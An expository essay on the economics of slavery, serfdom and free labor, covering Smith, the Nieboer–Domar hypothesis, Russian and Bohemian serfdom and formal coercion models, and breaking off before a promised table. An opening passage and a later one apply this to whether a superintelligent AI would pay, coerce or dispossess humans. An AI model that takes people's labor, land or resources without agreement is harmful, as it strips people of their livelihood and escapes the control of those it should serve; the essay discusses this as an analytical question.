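# Coerced and Free Labor: What Slavery and Serfdom Show About When the Powerful Take Instead of Pay

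## Paying, coercing or doing without: the question and its terms

Coerced labor is work that someone obtains by force or the threat of force, as in slavery, serfdom or forced labor for a state. Free labor is work that people do under an agreement they may refuse or leave. Rulers, landowners and merchants have used both, sometimes in the same country in the same decade, and economists and historians have long tried to explain why the powerful choose one over the other. The powerful can also do without the workers altogether.

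The history of coerced and free labor now bears on a dispute about how an AI would treat humans if it became so capable that no government could make it keep a bargain. Some people expect it to deal fairly with them anyway, because willing workers produce more than forced ones. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) makes a related argument. An AI that takes too much today leaves people with little reason to produce tomorrow, so a patient AI holds back, though where people cannot flee, it taxes them and never pays. Others answer that these incentives matter only to a party that needs workers. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) points to what happened to horses once people had cars, as a case where an animal's work can be worth less than its hay. Both sides' claims are partly about labor, on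 which there are several thousand years of evidence.

### What a worker may refuse, leave and own

Labor systems differ in whether workers can refuse a job, leave it later, and keep property. The table shows what was usual under each system, though practice varied a great deal.

| System | Refuse the work? | Leave it? | Own property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | No | No, and the master may sell the person to someone else | Not in law; the master owns whatever the slave produces |
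| Serfdom | No; children inherit the status | Only with the lord's permission | Often the use of a plot and some belongings, subject to the lord's claims |
| Indenture | Yes, before signing | Not until the term ends | Yes, though usually little before the term ends |
| Forced labor for a state | No | Not until the state allows it | Usually yes; pay varies |
| Wage labor | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the wage |

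Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century Scottish economist, defined slavery strictly in his lectures on law. According to Garrett (2025) in *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets*, Smith's definition gives the master the power of life and death over the slave, the power to dispose of the slave's liberty in any way, including by transfer to a new master, and the sole right to whatever the slave produces or uses.

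Serfdom took less from people than slavery did. In Book III of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith described European serfs as slaves of a milder kind. By his account, a lord could sell serfs only with the land, could not sell a husband and wife to different buyers, and faced a penalty, generally small, for maiming or murdering them. Many serfs owned property, though Smith believed they could not, and a few grew richer than their free neighbors. Their obligations also varied widely. A Polish household commonly owed its lord a few days of work a year in the thirteenth century and six days a week in the eighteenth.

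Indenture is a mixed case. The worker freely signs a contract for a fixed number of years, often in exchange for passage overseas, but the labor is then coerced because the worker cannot quit before the term is up.

### How common coercion has been

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2011) starts from the observation that the threat of force stood behind the bulk of labor transactions for most of human history, although people in rich countries today tend to think of wage labor as normal. The paper's examples include Greece, Egypt, Rome, several Islamic and Asian empires and most known pre-Columbian civilizations, then the plantations of the Caribbean, Brazil and the American South and the mines of Spanish America. In Europe outside the cities, feudal obligations remained the most important form of employment until the nineteenth century. The paper's epigraph comes from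 the historian M. I. Finley, who applied a Southern euphemism for slavery to wage labor instead: "free labor, wage labor, is the peculiar institution." In England at the time of the Domesday survey of 1086, slaves made up about 9 percent of the population, villeins (the main class of English serfs) about 35 percent, and freeholders 12 percent.

The standard legal definition of forced labor comes from the *Forced Labour Convention* (1930) of the International Labour Organization, now a United Nations agency. It covers work "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" and for which that person "has not offered himself voluntarily." The convention exempts compulsory military service if the work is purely military, normal civic duties, work in emergencies such as war or flood, and minor communal services. It also exempts convict labor, provided that a public authority supervises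 it and does not hand the convicts over to private companies.

The definition does not depend on pay. The delegates allowed officials to keep forcing people to work for public purposes during a transitional period, but in most such cases the officials had to pay at least the going local rate. They generally also had to satisfy themselves first that they could not get volunteers on those terms. Someone who earns the market wage but could not refuse the work is still a forced worker. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that coerced laborers often receive incomes close to those of comparable free workers.

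*Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), by the International Labour Organization, the anti-slavery group Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration, is the latest worldwide count. It estimates that 27.6 million people were in forced labor on any given day in 2021. That is 3.5 of every thousand people in the world, and 2.7 million more people than in 2016. States imposed the work on 3.9 million of them, over half through abuses of compulsory prison labor. Private employers and traffickers accounted for the rest. The most common method of coercion was withholding wages, which kept workers from leaving for fear of losing what they had already earned. It had affected 36 percent of people in forced labor. Confinement and physical violence were less common. No single source was reliable enough, so the researchers combined 68 household surveys with case records of trafficking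 victims. They suspect that the figure for children is far too low.

### One farm

A landowner who grows wheat, for example, might harvest 400 bushels a year with nine workers and 440 with ten. The tenth worker's marginal product, the extra output from adding one more worker, is 40 bushels. The subsistence cost, which covers that worker's food, clothing and shelter, is 15 bushels a year. The surplus is what the landowner keeps after paying the worker, or after feeding and guarding a coerced one.

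The wage a landowner must pay a free worker depends on the worker's outside option, the best life he or she could get by leaving. If a nearby town offers a living worth 25 bushels, the landowner has to pay about 25 of the 40 bushels the worker produces and keeps 15. With force, the landowner pays only the 15 bushels of subsistence plus perhaps 5 for an overseer, 20 in all. If forced workers did the same work as free ones, coercion would leave a larger surplus of 20. But if a forced worker does only as much as punishment can extract and produces 32, the surplus falls to 12, and the landowner does better to hire.

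The productivity gap is the free worker's output minus the coerced worker's, here 40 − 32 = 8. The cost gap is the free worker's wage minus the full cost of keeping and guarding a coerced worker, here 25 − 20 = 5. Hiring is more profitable than coercion when the productivity gap exceeds the cost gap. If the town's offer rises to 30 while the cost of guarding stays the same, the cost gap grows to 10. Hiring then leaves a surplus of only 10, while coercion still leaves 12, so the landowner has a reason to use force. The economist Evsey Domar based a well-known explanation of serfdom on this conflict between high wages and landowners' incomes.

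Force works largely by making a worker's outside option worse. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the employer first invests in "guns," their shorthand for every coercive tool from armed guards to the confiscation of identity papers. A worker who refuses the job then gets only *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is the value of the outside option and *g* is the harm the employer can inflict before the worker escapes. To hold someone at 15 bushels when the town offers 30, the landowner has to reduce the value of leaving by at least 15 bushels.

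### Smith's claim that slave labor costs the most

Smith thought that nearly everywhere, slaves cost their masters more than free workers would. Slaves' work seems to cost only their keep, he wrote, but it "is in the end the dearest of any." Because slaves cannot acquire property, he argued, their only interest is to eat as much and work as little as they can, and a master can get more work than covers their keep only by violence. Smith compared them with the *métayers* of France, sharecroppers who split the harvest equally with the landlord. The landlord supplied the seed, cattle and tools in either case, but the sharecropper gained from a bigger harvest and the slave did not. Because the landlord took half the harvest, though, *métayers* had no reason to put their own savings into the land, and landlords complained that the sharecroppers used the farm's cattle for carting, which earned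 them money they didn't have to share.

The philosopher David Hume had already made a shorter version of the case, which Garrett quotes. Hume argued that a master must feed and clothe a slave and does no more for a servant, so the slave's purchase price is money lost. He added that slaves never do as much work from fear of punishment as free workers do from fear of dismissal.

Neither man compared the accounts of slave and free farms. In Book III, Smith relies on a remark by Aristotle and complaints by the Roman writers Pliny and Columella about grain farming under slaves. Garrett points out that Smith softened his general rule with "it appears" and "I believe." Smith also knew, awkwardly for his rule, that the sugar plantations of the British West Indies, where slaves did all the work, generally made much larger profits than any other kind of farming known in Europe or America.

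Smith thought masters kept slaves because "the pride of man makes him love to domineer." Masters hate having to persuade people they regard as inferiors, he argued, so they will generally choose slaves over free workers wherever the law allows it and the crop can bear the expense. Sugar could bear it easily, tobacco less so, and grain not at all, which was Smith's explanation for why free workers did most of the farming in the English colonies that grew grain. On this account, slavery is a luxury that masters buy out of their profits. Scholars disagree about what exactly masters enjoy. Garrett takes the love of domineering to be any desire to hold others below oneself and unable to resist, while *Domination vs Persuasion* locates most of the pleasure in having others serve one's ends without having to convince them.

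However, Smith needs to appeal to a taste for domination only if free workers would have earned the sugar planters more, which he does not show. Garrett fills part of this gap using Smith's other writings and the history of the islands. Free workers had little reason to take jobs in places where laborers died within ten years, much of a planter's wealth consisted of the slaves themselves, and planters used their political influence to protect their monopolies. Garrett therefore reads the claim as advice to legislators about a nation's long-run wealth, not to planters about present profits. That is probably the fairest reading, but it makes the claim much narrower than the slogan.

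### Output, profit and unwanted people

Arguments that start from Smith often conflate three questions: whether coercion lowers total output, whether it lowers the master's profit, and what the powerful do with people whose work they do not want.

Theory alone does not settle whether coerced workers produce more than free ones. In Smith's account, a slave works less than a free worker. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the coerced worker works harder, because an employer who wants high effort must often pay rewards, and force lets the employer avoid some of those payments. Coercion still always lowers total welfare in the model, since the worker loses more than the employer gains. Evidence that slave plantations were productive would therefore not count in slavery's favor, and their owners could have profited even if the plantations were unproductive.

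The farm example shows why. With the town offering 30 bushels, coercion cuts the tenth worker's output from 40 to 32 but raises the landowner's surplus from 10 to 12. The worker drops from 30 bushels to 15. Of the 15 bushels lost, the landowner gains 2, 5 go to guarding, and 8 are never grown. A master who cares only about money can keep up this arrangement indefinitely. Forced labor is still profitable today. The trade publication Just Style reported a 2024 ILO estimate that traffickers and criminals make close to $10,000 in profit per victim, up from an inflation-adjusted $8,269 a decade earlier. The estimate doesn't show how much the same employers would have made by hiring workers instead.

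None of this helps people whose work nobody wants. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) gives two reasons why a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have little use for slaves: slavery is probably a poor way to get work out of people, and machines would do the physical work better while the AI did its own thinking. Both may well be true, but the first is a reason to pay people, while the second is a reason not to employ them on any terms.

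People also own things besides their labor. Slavers kidnapped Ottobah Cugoano from the Gold Coast when he was ten. He later gained his freedom in England and became a leading abolitionist writer, and he saw slavery as kidnapping and theft. Garrett argues that Smith missed this by treating slavery as one way among others of getting work done. In Cugoano's view, slavery is a form of expropriation, which means taking what someone has without agreed payment. Those who take labor this way may take land or goods instead. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the European conquest of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labor was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than their land.

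Finally, suppose the landowner buys a machine, and the tenth worker now adds only 10 bushels a year. Keeping the worker alive takes 15, so neither paying nor coercing the worker can produce a surplus, however willing the worker is. A household that feeds itself from its own plot takes nothing from the landowner, who may therefore leave it alone. But if the plot would yield the landowner 12 bushels a year, the landowner gains by taking it, unless the law, the landowner's conscience or the family's resistance outweighs that gain.

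## Scarce labor and free land: the Nieboer–Domar hypothesis

In the farm example, a better offer from the town gave the landowner a reason to use force. The Nieboer–Domar hypothesis applies the same reasoning to a whole country. Where good land is plentiful and workers are few, people can make a decent living on their own farms, so nobody will work for a wage low enough to leave a landowner a profit. Anyone who wants to live off other people's work then has to coerce them. Where land is scarce and workers are plentiful, landowners can live off rent without using force. Economists measure the difference by the land-labor ratio, the amount of usable land per worker, which is high where labor is scarce.

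### Wakefield, Loria, Nieboer and Domar

The idea grew out of complaints from the colonies. Edward Gibbon Wakefield, a British writer whose book on the art of colonization Domar dates to 1834, held that where land was cheap and people were free, employers could hardly find workers at any wage. He doubted that even a tenth of the people in the northern American states were hired laborers, while in England most people were laborers. He wanted colonial governments to charge for land and use the money to bring over more workers.

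In 1830 the Provisional Committee, a London group promoting "systematic colonization," had already described the problem in *A Statement of the Principles and Objects of a Proposed National Society*. Employers paid for indentured workers' passage, but the workers left soon after landing. A leading landowner in New South Wales reported that no settler there had ever kept such servants from growing dissatisfied and leaving. According to the committee, American employers before the Revolution had held their indentured servants only by "an excessive tyranny." Few people then volunteered, and the shortage led to kidnapping.

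The Italian economist Achille Loria took up the idea in 1893, and the Dutch ethnologist Herman Nieboer tested it in *Slavery as an Industrial System* (Nieboer 1900). Nieboer rejected the view, held by many scholars of the time, that every society passed through slavery at a certain stage of its development. He looked for the conditions under which slavery was useful, using data on 391 tribal societies, according to a 1966 reassessment quoted in latincaribliograph's *Slavery as an Industrial System* (2017). He distinguished peoples with open resources, where anyone could get land or another means of living, from peoples with closed resources, where some people could not. He concluded that slavery and serfdom exist only where resources are open, and that workers who depend on wages exist only where they are closed. He made an exception for simple societies of hunters and fishers.

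Evsey Domar, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the same idea from Russian history. He had taught it for about a dozen years without writing it up, because someone had told him it was old and well known. When he finally searched the library, he found Nieboer's work. Domar presented *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969) to the Economic History Association and published it as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (Domar 1970). His main addition was a short economic model.

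### Domar's model

Domar begins with a country where farming needs only labor and land, and land of the same quality is available everywhere. Each additional worker takes up more land, so the hundredth worker adds as much to the harvest as the first. The marginal product of labor therefore equals the average product, the harvest divided by the number of workers. If both are 100 bushels, a family on its own farm earns 100 bushels per worker. A landowner has to pay a hired worker at least that much, which leaves the landowner nothing. Tenants can farm equally good land for free, so they will not pay rent either, and the country ends up as one of family farms.

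Domar then takes into account that some land is more fertile or closer to a market, and that farmers also need seed, animals, tools and skill. People who own these things can pay workers what they would earn elsewhere and still profit. But as long as starting a farm is cheap and incomes are high, a good worker can save or borrow enough to leave, so large estates stay rare, as they did in the American North in the colonial period and the nineteenth century.

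Suppose the government now wants to create a class of landowners who do not farm. It first gives them the sole right to own land. Every peasant must work for some landowner, but may choose which one. A landowner who offers 60 bushels to a worker who adds 100 to the harvest will lose that worker to a neighbor offering 70, and the bidding continues until the wage is close to 100. Since land is still abundant, the marginal product of labor is still close to the average product, so the landowners pay out nearly the whole harvest in wages and earn almost nothing from their land.

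Next, the government ends the peasants' right to move. Lords stop bidding for their labor, and each can keep everything his peasants produce above subsistence. In practice, custom and the risk of flight, which was common in Russia, limited what lords took. Domar notes that Russian serfs survived and even multiplied while working for themselves half the time or less. If a family could feed itself on half its working time, its full working time must have produced at least twice its subsistence.

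Domar concludes that any two of free land, free peasants and non-working landowners can exist together, but never all three. If land and peasants are both free, nobody pays rent, so non-working landowners have nothing to live on. If land is free and non-working landowners exist, someone must be keeping the peasants from leaving. If free peasants support non-working landowners, land must be scarce enough that people will pay to use it.

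"Free" land in this rule means abundant land, even if someone holds title to it. Domar thought Nieboer's definition relied too much on law. The rule covers only landowners who live off their estates, because a government could leave the peasants free, tax them and pay the idle class out of the revenue. Moscow's rulers gave out land because they could not raise enough in taxes to support their army.

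### When freeing a worker pays

According to the traditional explanation, slavery disappeared because free workers are better motivated and so produce more. Domar accepts that abolition may benefit the nation for that reason, but an individual owner applies the test from the farm example and frees a worker only if the productivity gap exceeds the cost gap. In Domar's symbols, the condition is

*P*<sub>f</sub> − *P*<sub>s</sub> > *W*<sub>f</sub> − *W*<sub>s</sub>,

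where *P* is a worker's output, *W* is what the worker costs the owner, and the small letters stand for free and slave. Domar counts medical care and extra supervision in *W*<sub>s</sub>.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the test. In both cases, a coerced worker produces a fifth less than a free one and costs 40 to feed and 15 to guard.

| | Free land | Crowded land |
|---|---|---|
| Free worker's output | 100 | 50 |
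| Free worker's wage | 100 | 50 |
| Coerced worker's output | 80 | 40 |
| Cost of feeding and guarding | 55 | 55 |
| Productivity gap | 20 | 10 |
| Cost gap | 45 | −5 |
| Owner's surplus from hiring | 0 | 0 |
| Owner's surplus from coercion | 25 | −15 |

Where land is free, coercion reduces output by 20 units, but this does not deter the owner, because a free worker would have kept those units. If the worker were freed, the worker's income would rise from 40 to 100 and the owner would lose 25. Where land is crowded, the free wage is below the cost of feeding and guarding a coerced worker, so hiring is more profitable. Under these assumptions, coercion stops being profitable when a free worker's output and wage fall below about 69.

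A landowner on crowded land can be rich even while making no profit on the last worker hired. Where land is scarce, each additional worker adds less output than the one before. Ten workers might produce 700 in total, with the tenth adding only 50. If the landowner pays each worker 50, wages come to 500 and the remaining 200 is rent.

Under Domar's test, economic progress will not necessarily end slavery. Better tools may widen the productivity gap, but they also tend to raise free wages, while the cost of keeping a slave need not change. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which separated cotton fiber from seed, made American slavery much more profitable. American planters probably used more capital and better methods than Russian landowners, and they defended slavery more zealously. Domar thought crowding was more likely than technical progress to end slavery.

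Domar also answers Hume's argument that the purchase price of a slave is money lost. Where owners trade slaves freely, the price rises to about the present value of what the slave will produce beyond upkeep. If a coerced worker yields a surplus of 25 a year indefinitely and investors can earn 10 percent elsewhere, buyers will bid up to 250. A buyer who pays that much earns only the usual 10 percent, because earlier owners have already taken the rest of the profit as a capital gain, and may well complain that slaves are too expensive. Masters' complaints about the cost of slaves are therefore weak evidence that slavery was unprofitable, and a high price suggests that it was profitable.

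### Russia between 1550 and 1650

Before 1550 Russian peasants were free, and a century later they were serfs. Domar tried to explain the timing, relying mainly on the Russian historian Vasily Kliuchevsky for the facts. Until the middle of the fifteenth century, Moscow fought few foreign wars. It was also the safest place in the area, so its population grew dense. Landowners could probably live off rents from free peasants.

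Both conditions then changed. Moscow fought Poland-Lithuania and Sweden in 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595, and the Crimean Tatars almost continuously. It relied on large armies, with a reported 300,000 men under arms during one of Ivan the Terrible's wars. The government paid its soldiers, called servitors, with estates whose peasants were supposed to support them.

Meanwhile peasants were leaving for the Volga, where the conquest that began in 1552 had opened up large areas of better soil. They went to escape high taxes, Ivan's terror and Tatar raids. Landowners in the depopulated center competed fiercely for the peasants who remained. Great magnates usually won because they could offer privileges and protection, so they supported free movement. The servitors lost workers and wanted the government to stop peasants from moving. In 1610 and 1611, when leaders of the gentry militia negotiated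 with the Polish king over putting his son on the throne in Moscow, they demanded that the treaty ban peasant movement.

Others also had reasons to keep peasants in place. Migration disrupted tax collection. Peasant communities owed taxes jointly, so when a few families left, those who stayed had to pay more until the next census. The magnates, meanwhile, lost much of their power, partly to Ivan and partly in the civil wars after his death. The government restricted movement step by step until the peasants were serfs.

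Kliuchevsky had put more weight on debt, which he thought already tied most peasants to their landlords. Domar asks why the government would then have needed laws to stop them from moving. He also points to signs that labor was scarce. In the seventeenth century the state replaced its basic land tax with a tax on households. Even in the early nineteenth century, Russian novelists conveyed landowners' standing by how many "souls," or registered male peasants, they held, and seldom mentioned acreage.

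More recent work emphasizes the role of soldiers. In *All Along the Watchtower*, Matranga and Natkhov (2026) digitized seventeenth-century population data and studied the fortified lines that Russia built across its southern frontier against nomadic raiders. The state gave land along the lines to the soldiers who guarded them. The soldiers could not farm while on duty, and they could not attract peasants because the state had chosen the land for defense, not for its soil. They petitioned together for limits on peasants' movement, which the state gradually granted.

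Matranga and Natkhov found that districts on the defense lines had more serfs, more military landholders and more estates of up to 25 serf households, about enough to support a soldier's family. They did not find the same pattern for merchants, artisans or non-serf peasants. Because the state might have built the lines where serfdom was already strong, they used terrain maps to work out the nomads' best invasion routes and, from those, the best places for a line. They conclude that politics mattered more than the land-labor ratio. In a 2022 seminar, Matranga presented the study as a test of Domar against the historian Richard Hellie, who stressed the military class.

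Domar named two causes of Russian serfdom: abundant land and a government determined to support a large class of servitors. Soldiers on the frontier needed a ban on peasant movement because the peasants had better places to go. Comparing districts can show where serfdom took hold, but not the effect of any labor shortage they all shared.

### What the model leaves to politics

Domar admitted that his model was much weaker than it looked, because he could not explain what governments do. Free land is neither necessary nor sufficient for serfdom. Serfdom can outlast free land, and in the Russian part of Ukraine the state introduced it in the eighteenth century, after free land had run out. Without government action, free land produces free farmers. This was Domar's second disagreement with Nieboer, who had treated open resources as nearly a necessary and sufficient condition and had ignored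 the role of government.

For the same reason, the model cannot predict what happens to peasants when the land-labor ratio changes. If the population falls, each worker becomes more valuable, which benefits peasants who stay free but also gives lords more reason to bind them. The Black Death is a difficult case for the hypothesis, since English serfdom did not return after it, and Domar had to turn to politics to explain why. The American South, he wrote, fit his hypothesis almost too easily, but he could not explain why Northern farmers used so few slaves, since much of the work on Southern farms resembled their own. Domar said he would need help from historians and political scientists to bring politics into the model. He still expected serfdom and slavery to be more common where land was free.

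Later studies of single countries support that modest version. Klein and Ogilvie used records from more than 11,000 Bohemian villages in 1757 and found harsher serfdom where there was more land per worker, after controlling for other influences, according to a summary in Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018). Pastore, in *Factor Proportions, Public Finances, and Property Rights on Labor Resources*, found that scarce labor also contributed to coercion in colonial Paraguay, but that officials and private landowners did not play the roles Domar's account predicts.

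### When a few families own the land

Domar's claim that landowners earn little from free peasants depends on landowners competing for workers. With hundreds of estates, someone will always bid for an underpaid worker, but if there are only two, their owners may agree not to. *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* (Conning 2004) turns Domar's argument into a formal model that includes the initial distribution of land and landlords' market power.

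*Freedom, Servitude and Voluntary Labor* (Conning and Kevane 2005) gives an example in which two landlord families own 80 percent of the land and 80 peasant families own the rest. Peasants know how to run farms, and landlords can force them to do manual work but cannot force them to use this skill. If everyone competes, each landlord earns 19 units, about 95 percent of it from land. As more land becomes available without more workers, rents and the landlords' income fall.

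The landlords can instead enslave half the peasants. They then keep most of what those peasants produce, but lose tenants whose skill had made the land worth renting. Even ignoring the cost of guarding slaves, landlords earn more from slavery than from free tenants only when land per worker rises above about 1.25 times its starting level. Enslavement also makes rented land and hired labor cheaper for the farmers who remain free, which may help explain why small white farmers in the American South supported slavery even if they owned no slaves.

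A third possibility is that the two landlords collude by dividing the peasants between them and agreeing not to take each other's. Each peasant gets a single offer that combines a plot, a fixed rent and compulsory work on the landlord's own fields. The tenant may not sublet the plot or hire anyone without permission. A peasant who refuses can only farm alone. If a peasant farming alone has an eighth of a unit of land, while the landlord would lease out a full unit, each landlord's income rises from 19 to about 33. Total output does not change, and every peasant signs voluntarily because farming alone is worse.

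Landowners who act together can take a large part of the harvest from legally free peasants even when land is abundant. But this cooperation is hard to sustain, because each landlord can gain by luring away the others' tenants, and tenants gain by neglecting the landlord's fields to work their own. Conning and Kevane argue that serfdom kept landlords from luring away tenants by making it illegal for peasants to move. When governments abolished slavery or serfdom, landowners often pushed for vagrancy laws and for limits on where freed people could live or own land.

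### Guards and thin populations

Hunter-gatherers rarely kept slaves, even though they had more land per person than anyone. Scarce labor therefore does not lead straight to slavery. Lagerlöf (2006), in *Slavery and other property rights*, says that Domar's hypothesis cannot explain why hunter-gatherers kept so few slaves, and traces this to the need for guards, who have to eat but grow no food, and whom a small society can hardly spare.

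In Lagerlöf's model, output is *A*<sup>α</sup>*L*<sup>1−α</sup>, where *L* is the number of people working the land, *A* is the amount of land adjusted for how productive it is, and α is the share of output that goes to land. The elite chooses the most profitable of three systems:

- Equal division: everyone, the elite included, gets the same share.
- Free labor: the elite owns the land and pays workers their marginal product.
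- Slavery: the elite owns the land and the people, and feeds both slaves and guards at subsistence.

In this example, α is one half, *A* is 100, each person eats 1 unit, and every two slaves need one guard. The table gives the income of each member of the elite as the population grows.

| People per member of the elite | Equal division | Slavery | Free labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **10** | 7.2 | 5 |
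| 4 | 5 | **12.3** | 10 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 16.7 | **20** |

With 4 people, for example, free workers produce 20 and the elite keeps half, or 10. Under slavery, about 1.3 of the 4 stand guard and the rest produce only 16.3, but the elite keeps everything except the 4 units of food, or 12.3. With 16 people, the free wage drops to 1.25, which is hardly more than the food a slave needs, and free workers need no guards. Slavery is most profitable at middling population density.

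Population and farming methods also affect each other in the model. Better harvests let people raise more children, and crowding pushes them to farm more intensively. A society can therefore move from equal division to slavery, and then to free labor. This sequence roughly matches the pattern in the *Ethnographic Atlas*, the anthropologist George Murdock's database of more than a thousand societies. Slavery is most common among peoples who farmed with metal tools but without plows, and less common among both hunter-gatherers and plow farmers.

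The same logic works in reverse when land becomes more productive or more plentiful. If *A* rises from 100 to 400 in the illustration while the population stays at 16, slavery yields 49 and free labor only 40. Lagerlöf uses this to explain why Europeans, most of whom had given up serfdom at home, brought slavery to the Americas. But the same reasoning implies that an industrial revolution should have brought slavery back, so he adds the assumption that guarding becomes more expensive once production is industrial. The basic model therefore does not explain why modern economies have free labor.

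An earlier version, *The Roads To and From Serfdom* (Lagerlöf 2002), compares slave imports across the Atlantic world. Europe, the United States and the region around Argentina have similar climates, and the less densely populated ones imported more slaves. Density alone explains little outside that comparison. In his figures, the Caribbean islands had about twelve times as many people per square kilometer as the United States, but they imported 42 percent of the slaves and the United States only 4.5 percent. Lagerlöf attributes the difference to the Caribbean's warm climate and easy access to European markets. Sugar grew well on the islands and sold for a high price, which made each worker's labor more valuable.

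### The test on African societies

Africa is a natural place to test the hypothesis because many historians have argued that sparse population explains both why slavery was widespread there before colonial rule and why land rights were often loosely defined. Fenske (2012), in *Does land abundance explain African institutions?*, tested this view on 1,205 societies from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, using maps of climate, soil and terrain, and estimates of historical population. Of the 1,040 societies with information on slavery, 54 percent had practiced it.

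Slavery was most common at middling population densities, as Lagerlöf's model implies. It was present in 83 percent of African societies, which averaged 35 people per square mile, and in 54 percent of those in East and South Asia, which averaged 154. In North America, where the average was 5, 27 percent of societies had slaves. The Pacific islands do not fit this pattern, because they were slightly denser than Africa on average but only 24 percent of their societies had slaves.

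Fenske is cautious about the pattern because the same geography shapes both population and institutions, and because any theory that places slavery at a middle stage of development would predict the same pattern. He also says that all reconstructions of historical population are guesses. The evidence on escape is mixed. Slavery was more common in hot places, where a runaway might struggle to survive, but also in rugged ones, where a runaway could hide more easily. Crops also mattered, but not in a way that clearly supports any theory.

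Fenske's conclusions became weaker in later drafts. In a 2010 draft, he wrote that his results fit the data better than other theories of slavery did. By March 2012, he had found that the theory could explain differences between regions of the world but not within them, possibly because neighboring societies influenced one another. The July 2012 version does not support any theory without qualification.

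The hypothesis fits the evidence better in a study of a single people over time. *Land abundance and economic institutions* (Fenske 2012) uses colonial court records to study the Egba of Nigeria between 1830 and 1914. Their land rights were loosely defined, they relied on forced and dependent labor, and borrowers pledged labor as security for loans, all of which the theory predicts where land is plentiful and people are few. But land was scarce during an early period, which changed how the Egba owned it, and they bought and sold the most valuable plots.

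## Places to run to and the cost of force

The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and killed a third or more of the population within a few years. The survivors had much more land per person, which by Domar's reasoning should have given lords everywhere a stronger incentive to bind their peasants. But by 1500 serfdom had declined in most of western Europe. In Bohemia and most of east-central Europe, it survived and grew harsher, a development historians call the second serfdom.

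### The dispute over the Black Death

Michael Postan, a historian of medieval England, explained why serfdom weakened in the west. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, population growth had left English serfs with few better places to go, and lords demanded more labor from them. The plague then emptied farms and workshops. A serf whose lord asked for too much could now take over a vacant holding or find work in a town, so lords had to ask for less. Scarce labor thus gave serfs a way to escape, whereas in Domar's account it gives lords a motive to use force. The economists Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas extended Postan's explanation to western Europe as a whole.

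English landowners did try force. In 1351 Parliament capped wages at about their pre-plague level and made it an offense to refuse work at those rates. Serfdom declined anyway over the following century. The landowners had the motive Domar describes, but many were also short of tenants and willing to take in tenants from other estates.

In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner replied that scarce labor could not explain either outcome, since land per worker had risen across the continent and serfdom had then grown stronger in some places and weaker in others. He argued that the outcome depended on class struggle, and that serfdom survived where lords were strong enough to impose it. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) reports that most later historians also dismissed the land-labor ratio but disagreed about what should replace it, proposing a different explanation for each country.

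Brenner's objection rules out any theory in which scarce labor always has the same effect. Scarcity could still have two opposing effects, one of which was stronger in western Europe and the other in eastern Europe.

Much of the hardening of serfdom in Bohemia came a century or more after the plague, so the labor shortage of 1350 can be only part of the explanation. Lords there were already taking forced labor by 1350, and they took more over the next half-century. Between 1450 and 1500, the crown and parliament passed laws that let lords demand still more and restrict migration. After 1550, many lords set up breweries, ironworks and fish farms and used serfs to run them, and burdens rose again during the Thirty Years' War (1618 to 1648). What lords could sell and where serfs could go in those later centuries must also have mattered.

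Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite earlier work by Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who found that Europeans were more likely to set up coercive institutions in colonies where the local population was dense. But Domar's reasoning would suggest that coercion was more likely where the population was sparse.

### How much force an employer buys

Acemoglu and Wolitzky put both effects of scarce labor into one model. It begins with one employer and one worker, who has no savings. The employer decides how much effort, *a*, to get out of the worker and how much force, *g*, to acquire. Effort is measured by the chance that the work succeeds, so it lies between 0 and 1. Success yields output worth *V*, its price times its quantity, and failure yields nothing.

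The employer sees the result but not the effort, and therefore pays a wage after success and punishes the worker after failure. Punishment itself costs nothing in the model, but acquiring the means of force costs *ηχ*(*g*), where *χ* rises at an increasing rate as *g* grows. The number *η* measures how expensive force is in general. It depends mainly on laws, institutions and technology, and is low where slavery is legal.

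As before, a worker who refuses the job ends up with *ū* − *g*, the outside option minus the harm done by force. To make the worker accept the job and put in effort *a*, the employer has to promise this wage after success:

*w* = (1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*) + *c*(*a*) + *ū* − *g*.

Here *c*(*a*) is the burden of effort on the worker, and *c*′(*a*) is how fast that burden grows with effort. The wage has to make up for the burden, the risk of punishment after bad luck, and what the worker could get by leaving. Each additional unit of force lowers the wage by one unit.

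The employer pays the wage only when the work succeeds, which happens with probability *a*. One more unit of force therefore saves *a* on average, and it costs *ηχ*′(*g*). The employer keeps adding force until the saving equals the cost:

*χ*′(*g*) = *a*/*η*.

Effort and force rise together because of this condition. A threat that cuts the wage by one bushel saves the employer a tenth of a bushel on average if the worker succeeds one time in ten, and nine-tenths of a bushel if the worker succeeds nine times in ten.

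More surprisingly, a better outside option reduces both effort and force. In the wheat farm example, the landowner needed more force to hold a worker when the town's offer improved, because the amount of work was fixed. Here the employer can also ask for less work. A better offer from the town raises the wage the employer must promise for success, which makes effort more expensive, so the employer settles for less of it. The work then succeeds less often, and the employer uses less force because force saves less money.

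These results apply when the employer punishes failure, as happens in every case below in which the worker works.

### A worked example

Suppose the burden of effort is *c*(*a*) = −ln(1 − *a*) − *a*. This is close to zero when the worker does little and grows without limit as success becomes certain. Let *χ*(*g*) = *g*²/2 and *η* = 2. Then *χ*′(*g*) = *g*, and the condition above becomes *g* = *a*/2, so the employer's level of force is half the worker's level of effort. The wage after success simplifies to −ln(1 − *a*) + *ū* − *g*.

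The employer's average profit is *a*(*V* − *w*) − *g*². It is highest where

*V* − *ū* + ln(1 − *a*) − *a*/(1 − *a*) + *a*/2 = 0.

For example, when output is worth 2 and the outside option is 0.5, an effort of 0.51 makes the left side 1.5 − 0.713 − 1.041 + 0.255, which is almost zero. The table gives the solution for this case and four others.

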